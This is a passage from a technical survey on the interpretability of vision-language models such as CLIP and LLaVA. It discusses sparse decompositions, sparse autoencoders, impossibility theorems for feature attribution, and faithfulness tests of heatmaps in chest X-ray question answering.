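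A neuron's second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images, and it points in roughly the same direction each time. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate this direction by a weighted sum of text vectors. These sums often combine unrelated things. The texts for one neuron include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a yacht, so we cannot tell from a large contribution by this neuron which of them the encoder detected.

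They used such overlaps to predict CLIP's mistakes. For example, they found words that share neurons with "deer" and had an image generator produce pictures of dogs alongside the things those words name. CLIP labelled 22.7% of these pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. In four other tasks, the method succeeded for 5.3% to 8% of pictures. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP, but the difference from the control suggests that the text descriptions contain information about the neurons.

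### Rewriting the vector as a list of words

Another approach ignores how the network produced the image vector and describes the finished vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. CLIP's text encoder turns each into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. SpLiCE then looks for weights $a$ that solve

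$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \|Ca - u\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|a\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards a close match with the image vector, and the second, the sum of the weights, pushes most weights to zero, usually leaving between 5 and 20 words. SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space.

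The vectors rebuilt from these words keep much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the original vectors is poor, often no better than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Some of the lost information was meaningful, since accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. Their suggestion that SpLiCE loses only noise therefore can't be the whole explanation.

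The method also assumes that CLIP represents a picture roughly as a sum of its concepts. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures on one canvas and approximated the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. The average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, as one would expect from a sum. But the cosine between the approximation and the real vector was 0.76, so the approximation accounts for about 58% of the vector's squared length. To the extent that the assumption holds, the problem of the red cube and the blue sphere remains, because a list of words doesn't show which color belongs to which shape.

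More than one list of concepts can also describe the same image vector. Suppose the vector for "yellow" is $(1,0)$, the one for "banana" is $(0,1)$, and the one for "ripe banana" is $(0.71, 0.71)$. An image vector of $(1,1)$ is then either "yellow" plus "banana", with weights that add up to 2, or "ripe banana" alone, with a weight of about 1.41. SpLiCE returns the second because its total weight is smaller. If "ripe banana" were not in the vocabulary, SpLiCE would return the first, so the explanation would change even though CLIP's computation stayed the same.

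### Learning the concepts from the vectors

A sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary instead. It is a small network trained on the vectors from one layer of a larger one. It converts a vector $v$ into a much longer list of numbers $s$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat v = b + \sum_j s_j d_j ,$$

where each unit $j$ has a learned direction $d_j$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error $\|v - \hat v\|^2$ while keeping $s$ sparse, either by penalising the sum of its entries or by allowing only the $K$ largest to be nonzero. For a caption vector $w$, the match score (before scaling) is then

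$$w\cdot v = w\cdot b + \sum_j s_j\,(w\cdot d_j) + w\cdot(v - \hat v).$$

Each unit has its own share of the score, and the last term is the share that the autoencoder fails to explain.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the trade-off between keeping the list of components short and keeping it accurate. Their Matryoshka design simultaneously learns to rebuild the vector from its largest unit, its two largest, its four largest and so on. The last column of the table shows how often a classifier chose the same ImageNet class for the rebuilt vector as for the original.

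| Autoencoder | Units at zero | Variance not explained | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| 64 largest units | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| 256 largest units | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on short lists | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The Matryoshka versions reconstruct the vector almost perfectly, but at least 17% of their several thousand units are active, so an explanation has at least 700 entries. The version with 64 units gives a list short enough for a person to read, but in 7% of cases what it leaves unexplained is enough to change the predicted class. Zaigrajew and colleagues verified the meanings of only a little over 120 units.

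*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for another set of autoencoders on CLIP. These autoencoders explained 31.3% of the variance with one active unit, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The paper also scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are, as measured by a separate image encoder. People asked which of two units had the more uniform images agreed with the score 79% of the time. CLIP's own neurons score far lower than the autoencoder's units. The best unit's score reaches its maximum in the widest autoencoders, partly because more units give more chances of a high score. The share of units with high scores falls once the autoencoder is more than four times as wide as the original layer.

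Uniform images make a unit easy to name, which is again closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a harder test. They changed one attribute in an image and checked whether the unit matched with that attribute responded in the expected direction while other units did not respond. They also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled networks to test heatmaps. Only their own measure, of those they examined, reliably distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders. Wider autoencoders sometimes did worse on the editing test, so a higher top score for uniformity need not mean better explanations.

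Explaining a match between an image and a text raises a further problem. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers trained autoencoders on CLIP's shared space and found that most units were active only for images or only for texts. A "banana" unit for images and another for texts can still produce a high score if their directions are similar, but the score is then a sum over pairs of units instead of shared concepts. *Sparse CLIP* trains the model itself to produce sparse vectors. An entry then adds to the dot product only when it is nonzero for both the image and the text, which makes the score easier to read. However, this explains a new model, not the CLIP models already in use.

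### An exact sum with uncertain names

All these decompositions calculate each component's share and then interpret what the component represents. In the banana example, the color head's shares add up correctly whatever the head is called. If the head actually responded to ripeness, it could output the same vector for this photograph, and the name "color" would be wrong. Text vectors cannot show which name is right, because "yellow" and "ripe" occur in similar captions and so are likely to have similar vectors, and a component that aligns with one will then align with the other. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a multimodal language model name each unit from its top images, but the same problem arises because ripe bananas are also yellow. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still describes establishing what a single concept represents as a central challenge.

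Changing a component and observing the output gives better evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on where the change is made. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's descriptions of portraits. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This selectivity is encouraging, but the classifier compares the rebuilt vector with a caption about glasses, so removing the text vector for "glasses" lowers that score almost by definition. The experiment shows that researchers can edit SpLiCE's description, but it doesn't show that CLIP used a separate component for glasses.

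Joseph and colleagues set one autoencoder unit at a time to a high value on all patches inside CLIP's image encoder and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over about 5,000 words. Of 12,000 units in a late layer, 1,322 (11%) had a strong effect concentrated on a few words, and about 100 moved all the probability to one word. A sampled quarter of the autoencoder's units reached about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a sampled quarter of CLIP's own neurons. However, most units had weak or diffuse effects, so this test doesn't support their names. Even a concentrated effect doesn't guarantee a single meaning, because a unit could raise the probabilities of both "carrot" and "organization". Very high values may also push the encoder into states that no photograph produces.

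Removing a component that is active in a real photograph partly avoids that last problem. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identifies groups of connected components in vision transformers that carry information about written words. Steering these groups reduced the success rate of typographic attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean images. This is strong evidence that the components matter for the attack, and stronger than naming a neuron after the images that activate it would provide.

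### From labels to answers

Most of these experiments concern classification, where the text is a class name, but some involve generated text. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), for example, reports that changing certain neurons in a language model that receives image features can remove concepts from its captions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to question answering by inserting an autoencoder between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA. When the researchers lowered the value of the unit for knives, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries and the cutting board. They also asked LLaVA to say in one word what an image showed, while setting one unit at a time to a high value. With a blank white image,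 the average similarity between the answer and the pictures that activate the unit rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, the average was 0.185 for random pairs of a picture and a class name and 0.283 for correct pairs.

A unit in the image encoder can therefore change the answer to a question. But the experiment used only one question, and the paper reports no accuracy on a VQA benchmark. It does not show whether the unit for "yellow" matters when someone asks about the banana's color but not when they ask how many bananas there are. CLIP's image encoder computes the same units for both questions, so any such difference must arise later, in the language model. A test would lower the unit on the fruit patches by the same amount for both questions and compare the answers.

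The decomposition into heads is even less directly related to LLaVA's answers, because it explains the final vector of CLIP's extra token, whereas LLaVA receives the patch vectors from an earlier layer. A color head that helps CLIP choose between two captions may contribute nothing to the vectors that LLaVA uses.

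## 2022–2026: testing whether explanations are faithful

A user who sees a high attribution on the fruit in the banana photograph will probably conclude that changing the fruit would change the score for "yellow". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied whether attributions justify such conclusions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version 2024). Their theorems cover integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

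### What complete and linear methods cannot settle

The theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the change in the output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baselines). It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

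Suppose a user wants to know how the score changes when one input moves by up to some distance $\delta$ and everything else stays fixed. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the score rises with this patch's brightness" and "the score falls", and has to choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Each is a worst case over all models that behave in that way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its attributions,

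$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both and so already reaches this limit.

An invented example with a single input shows why. The input is the brightness of one patch, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Each model's score changes linearly between the values in the table, and the last line continues slightly beyond 1.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Attribution | If the patch gets slightly brighter |
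|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | score rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | score falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | score rises |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but their scores change differently when the patch gets brighter. Models A and D are identical from 0.5 upwards, yet the patch gets all the attribution in one and none in the other. With one input, completeness means the attribution equals the score at 1 minus the score at 0, however the score behaves near 1. Linearity extends this result to the patch in models with many inputs whenever the score is a function of the patch plus functions of the other inputs.

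The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the user asks about. The theorem does not cover a word that is either present or masked, because that input has only two values, but it does cover the entries of the word's vector. Second, the model class must include models that combine any local behaviour with straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The scoring layer of iBOWIMG does not, because it is linear, and attributions for a linear model do reveal how the score responds.

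The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it does not show how often trained networks resemble models B and D. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of small images, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. They treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier, so the image result may not apply to heatmaps over larger regions. They did not test VQA models or CLIP.

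The gradient correctly measures how the score responds to small enough changes. The zero gradient that Sundararajan and colleagues counted as a failure in their levelled-off network is therefore correct for someone who wants to know what a small change would do now. Integrated gradients correctly measures how far the output has moved from the baseline. Users go wrong when they mistake one measurement for the other.

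Pair attributions have the same limitation, although the theorem does not cover them. If the image and the text each consist of a single number, the table of integrated Jacobians has one cell, which equals the pair difference. This difference depends on the score at only four points, so it does not determine how the score behaves near the actual photograph and caption.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings of inputs rather than their exact shares. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Images often meet this condition because neighbouring patches of a photograph are usually strongly correlated.

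### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. They prove how well this works for detecting whether the score responds to an input at all. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input. The user wants to distinguish a model that does not respond from one whose score changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random changes, there is a test that never raises a false alarm and has

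$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That many are needed for a guarantee that holds against every model with limited slope, but a user with a specific alternative in mind may need only one or two.

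Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. For questions about whether a finding is present, one replacement kept the correct answer the same and another reversed it. A model that bases its answer on the finding should change its answer only for the second.

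Three generative models and an image-only classifier changed 48% to 60% of their originally correct answers when the correct answer was reversed, and 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. They therefore use the X-ray, but not reliably. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% when the correct answer was reversed and 13.6% when it stayed the same, so its changes hardly depended on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Both models scored lower overall than a language model that received only the questions and got 55.3% right.

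LLaVA-Med would have given the same answer for any of the other X-rays, so no heatmap can explain why it answered "yes" instead of "no" for a particular one. Swapping the X-rays shows this without examining the model's internals. It does not show where in an X-ray the evidence lies, so it can only be a first step for models that do use the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-rays with noise or a photograph of a cat. The three generative models that use the image then said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. One of them, Gemma-4, often declined to answer and responded that the image showed no chest. As with masking, the probability of "yes" may fall merely because the picture no longer looks like an X-ray.

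### When either input is enough

Deletion and insertion tests also query the model, but they usually change one input and keep the other complete. Ky and colleagues analyse the case where either the image or the question alone is enough for the answer. Their example is the question "Is there a tennis racket?", with a hand-drawn box around the racket as the heatmap.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 whenever it has either the image or the question. In the deletion test, the probability stays at 1 as the test removes the racket and then the rest of the image. The area under the deletion curve is therefore 1, the worst possible score, although the heatmap marks the right region. In the insertion test, the probability is already 1 for a blank image because the question is complete. Every heatmap, even a random one, therefore gets an area of 1, the best possible score. The same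 happens when the test removes or adds words and keeps the image.

A deletion curve can also be flat because the model answers from the question alone. In that case, the box around the racket is unfaithful and its bad score is correct. The box, which Ky and colleagues call the ground truth, records what a person considers relevant. Blanking the question while keeping the image can distinguish the two cases. A model for which either input is enough would still answer "yes", while a model that relies only on the question would have no evidence for its answer.

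To measure how much this matters in practice, they ranked nine explanation methods by insertion area minus deletion area, once for image regions and once for words. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.06 over all their data, 0.22 on RePOPE (questions about whether an object is present) and 0.50 on MMStar (questions meant to require the image). With only nine methods, none of these values differs significantly from zero.

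Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text. But the two tests also assess different parts of an explanation, and a method may be good at ranking regions and bad at ranking words. In the LXMERT tests by Chefer and colleagues, five methods placed in nearly the same order for regions as for words when the most relevant inputs were removed first, with a $\tau$ of 0.8. So the disagreement is not inevitable, and redundancy may not be its only cause. The disagreement is still a good reason not to call a method faithful for doing well on only one of the tests.

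Researchers still rely on deletion. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) present a deletion result as validation that their heatmaps for questions about charts are causally faithful. Redundancy may be less of a problem there, because the wording of a question about a chart seldom gives away the answer, but this needs checking for each dataset.

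### Removing words and regions together

Ky and colleagues propose a test that removes words and regions at the same time and computes their pair difference. Let $I_k$ be the fraction $k$ of image regions that the explanation ranks highest, and $T_k$ the same fraction of the question's words. With $f$ as the probability of the model's answer, the deletion part of the test is

$$S_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\, T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T).$$

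The insertion part starts from a heavily blurred image and a masked question, written $\varnothing$, and adds the highest-ranked inputs:

$$S_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \varnothing) - f(\varnothing, T_k) + f(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves.

The next table shows this for four invented models in which only one region and one word can affect the output. Each model outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when both are missing. "First" means the explanation ranks the region and the word at the top, and "middle" means it ranks both exactly halfway down.

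| Model | Image deletion: first | Image deletion: middle | Joint test: first | Joint test: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive, half a point each | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Uses only the word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower scores are better in the deletion test, but higher scores are better in the joint test. For the AND model, the better explanation does better on both tests. For the model that uses only the word, every explanation gets a joint score of 0, even one that correctly puts all the weight on that word. The same is true of the additive model. Ky and colleagues' measure therefore gives high scores for identifying inputs that work together, and a low score is not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

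The test was designed for redundancy, but in the OR row the better explanation gets −1 and the worse one gets −0.5. The pair difference is negative when either input is enough, so finding the right inputs sooner lowers the score. The joint test avoids the flat curve, but it does not reward a correct explanation of a redundant answer. One could correct this by checking the sign of the model's interaction before deciding whether a high or a low score is better.

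As with other pair differences, part of the measured interaction may also come from using probabilities instead of answer scores.

To validate the measure, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the pair difference over all possible sets of other inputs. Computing the exact index for individual patches and words takes far too much computation, so they treated the highest-ranked regions as one input and the highest-ranked words as another, and merged the rest into a fixed number of groups. Over 200 examples, the rank correlation was 0.92, and the joint test took an average of 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the grouped index. The correlation is good evidence that averaging over the remaining groups changes little. But both measures use the same two groups of top-ranked inputs, so it does not show that the joint test captures interactions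 between individual words and patches.

They then tested the nine methods on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5. All three are generative vision-language models, so the results do not directly apply to fused-embedding models or dual encoders. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the scores across examples.

| Method | Joint score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.073 | 0.10 |
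| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 0.099 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights combined over layers | 0.101 | 0.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.13 |

AttnLRP passes the answer's score backwards through the model, dividing it among each layer's inputs, with special rules for attention. LLaVA-CAM and TAM are newer methods designed for generative models. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two mainly highlight conspicuous objects, so their explanations would look convincing without reflecting how the model combines image and text, but they did not test this separately.

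The differences between methods are small. AttnLRP beats random attribution by 0.029, while scores for the same method typically vary by more than 0.1 between examples. With complete datasets and three models, even small average differences are statistically significant, but they are little help in judging any one heatmap. The comparison also favours some methods over others. Ky and colleagues left out one of AttnLRP's recommended rules because it caused numerical errors, and they approximated integrated gradients with 5 steps instead of the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended.

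The joint test would be cheap for a dual encoder. If $g$ and $h$ are the image and text encoders and the score is their dot product, the deletion formula becomes

$$S_{\text{del}}(k) = \big(g(I) - g(I\setminus I_k)\big)\cdot\big(h(T) - h(T\setminus T_k)\big),$$

so each shortened image and each shortened text needs only one run of its encoder. Even so, the test could not check a full table of pairs. If the words "dog" and "cat" and both animals are among the top-ranked inputs, removing them gives the same result whichever word the table links to which animal.

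### X-ray questions with a verified region

Human-drawn boxes would be a better reference for heatmaps if we knew that the model had used what is inside them. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked this for each model and question before testing any heatmaps. They used three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and asked questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?".

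Each question had to pass three tests. First, the model had to answer correctly. Then an image-editing model called RadEdit removed the finding from the box, and the model had to change its answer. Finally, RadEdit changed the image outside the box, and the model had to keep its answer. This left 3,940 cases across six models and two ways of answering, directly or after written reasoning. All six are generative models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. Few questions passed all three tests; for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% did.

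Xiong and colleagues converted each heatmap to boxes and compared them with the experts' boxes. The table gives some results for direct answers, in percent. Overlap is the area the two sets of boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the fraction of the predicted area that lies in the experts' boxes, and recall is the fraction of the experts' boxes that the prediction covers.

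| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 |
| Random masks (RISE) | 19.2 | 50.4 | 24.2 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 |

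Gradient-weighted attention has the highest overlap on ImaGenome among the existing methods, but its recall of nearly 100% suggests that its boxes cover most of the X-ray. Integrated gradients marks a small area, and more than half of it lies outside the verified region. Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 existing methods reliably finds the evidence.

These numbers depend heavily on how the heatmap is converted to a box. When Xiong and colleagues chose the brightness threshold separately for each method and model instead of using one throughout, the average overlap for integrated gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%. The attributions were the same, so half of the improved score depended on a setting unrelated to faithfulness. A small heatmap can also be correct, since the model may need only part of what an expert marked. Precision is therefore the fairer measure here, and occlusion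 has the highest precision of the existing methods on ImaGenome.

MedFocus, their own method, is a form of occlusion that hides whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and reports the one that lowers the probability of the answer most. It has the highest overlap on all three collections, but it beats the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome and by only about 1 on VinDr-CXR. Its list of 11 anatomical regions comes from ImaGenome, which may have helped it on that collection.

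The filter improves on using human boxes as they are, because each remaining box affected the model's answer. But Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the box might not contain all the evidence. They also exclude wrong answers, for which a user may most need an explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out another concern, that an answer may change because of traces left by editing rather than because an object has disappeared. The edit outside the box partly controls for this, since the model kept its answer after that edit, but such traces might matter more in the region the question is about.

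### Attention and the effect of hiding patches

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied three checks to heatmaps for chest X-rays. They tested three versions of MedGemma, as well as LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL and CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays. Two image-only classifiers with Grad-CAM heatmaps served as controls. None of these is a joint-embedding model. The vision-language models are all generative, although MedGemma and LLaVA-RAD take their image encoders from the dual-encoder family.

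The first check compared the amount of attention inside a radiologist's box with the amount inside boxes placed elsewhere. For the original MedGemma on 637 X-rays, the value was 0.037 for the correct box and between 0.042 and 0.052 for the others. The model's attention was therefore slightly lower on the marked findings than in other places.

The second check used exact outlines of the findings in 643 X-rays. No heatmap for a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that both classifiers did significantly better than a control with shuffled maps, and conclude that the test can recognise a good heatmap. But the test separates the classifiers from only some of the heatmap methods for vision-language models. One classifier had 21% of its heatmap inside the outline, about the same as the best MedGemma result. Its hottest point fell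 inside in 37.5% of cases, compared with 40% to 51% for heatmaps that multiply MedGemma's attention by gradients. These MedGemma heatmaps also did better than their shuffled versions.

These two checks measure agreement with radiologists, and therefore plausibility. For the third check, which concerns the model itself, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch in turn with grey, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and correlated these changes with the attention on the patches.

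| Model | Correlation of attention with effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

In four of the five models, patches that received more attention tended to matter slightly less. LLaVA-RAD is the exception, but it gives the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, so the image has hardly any effect for its attention to match. Integrated gradients did no better on the MedGemma models. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the direction of each effect, they found correlations between −0.21 and −0.28. By comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion for an image classifier in 2016.

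On a second set of X-rays, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive rather than negative, between 0.05 and 0.06. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference because it misses evidence that neighbouring patches repeat. The results therefore suggest that attention is a poor guide to what matters in these models, but they do not show that attention is consistently lower on the patches that matter more.

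According to the study's overview, the classifiers passed all three checks, but the occlusion results include only the vision-language models. One classifier passed an insertion test, with an area of 0.690 compared with 0.666 for a random order. The difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but no larger than the upper limit that Sadanandan and Behzadan give for the vision-language models and describe as small. The controls make it less likely that the localisation measures are useless for X-rays, but they do not establish that a classifier's heatmap would pass the third check.

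Sadanandan and Behzadan could not access CheXagent's attention, so they only compared covering the radiologist's box with covering another region of the same size. The difference was close to zero on one dataset, but on VinDr-CXR covering the box had a much larger effect. The same model can therefore depend on the marked region in one dataset and not in another, so checking its explanations on one dataset gives weak evidence about whether they are faithful on another.

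### The same prediction with a different heatmap

The medical studies test generative models, but *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) examines CLIP, a dual encoder. It reports that CLIP's heatmaps can be altered without changing its prediction.

Heatmaps can differ between two similar images with the same label and still be faithful, because the model may compute that label differently for each image. CLIP might label one picture "banana" because of the fruit and a slightly different picture "banana" because of the background, and a faithful heatmap should then change. The scores behind the label can also change while the label stays the same. Gradient maps can also differ because the slope of a function can vary greatly between two nearby inputs with almost equal scores. Both maps would then accurately describe the effects of small changes to the input, but neither would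 be a good summary of why the model chose the label.

Testing whether an altered heatmap is faithful therefore requires the altered picture. One can cover the region that the new heatmap marks, then the region that the old one marked, and compare how each affects the margin between the chosen label and the next-highest-scoring label. If only the old region affects the margin, the new heatmap is wrong about this picture. If the new region now affects it, the heatmap has correctly recorded a change in what CLIP relies on, even though the label stayed the same.

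An explanation can change even when the prediction stays the same. This matters most when someone with an interest in the outcome supplies the image, because a reviewer who checks only that the label is right and the heatmap looks sensible could approve a decision for the wrong reasons.
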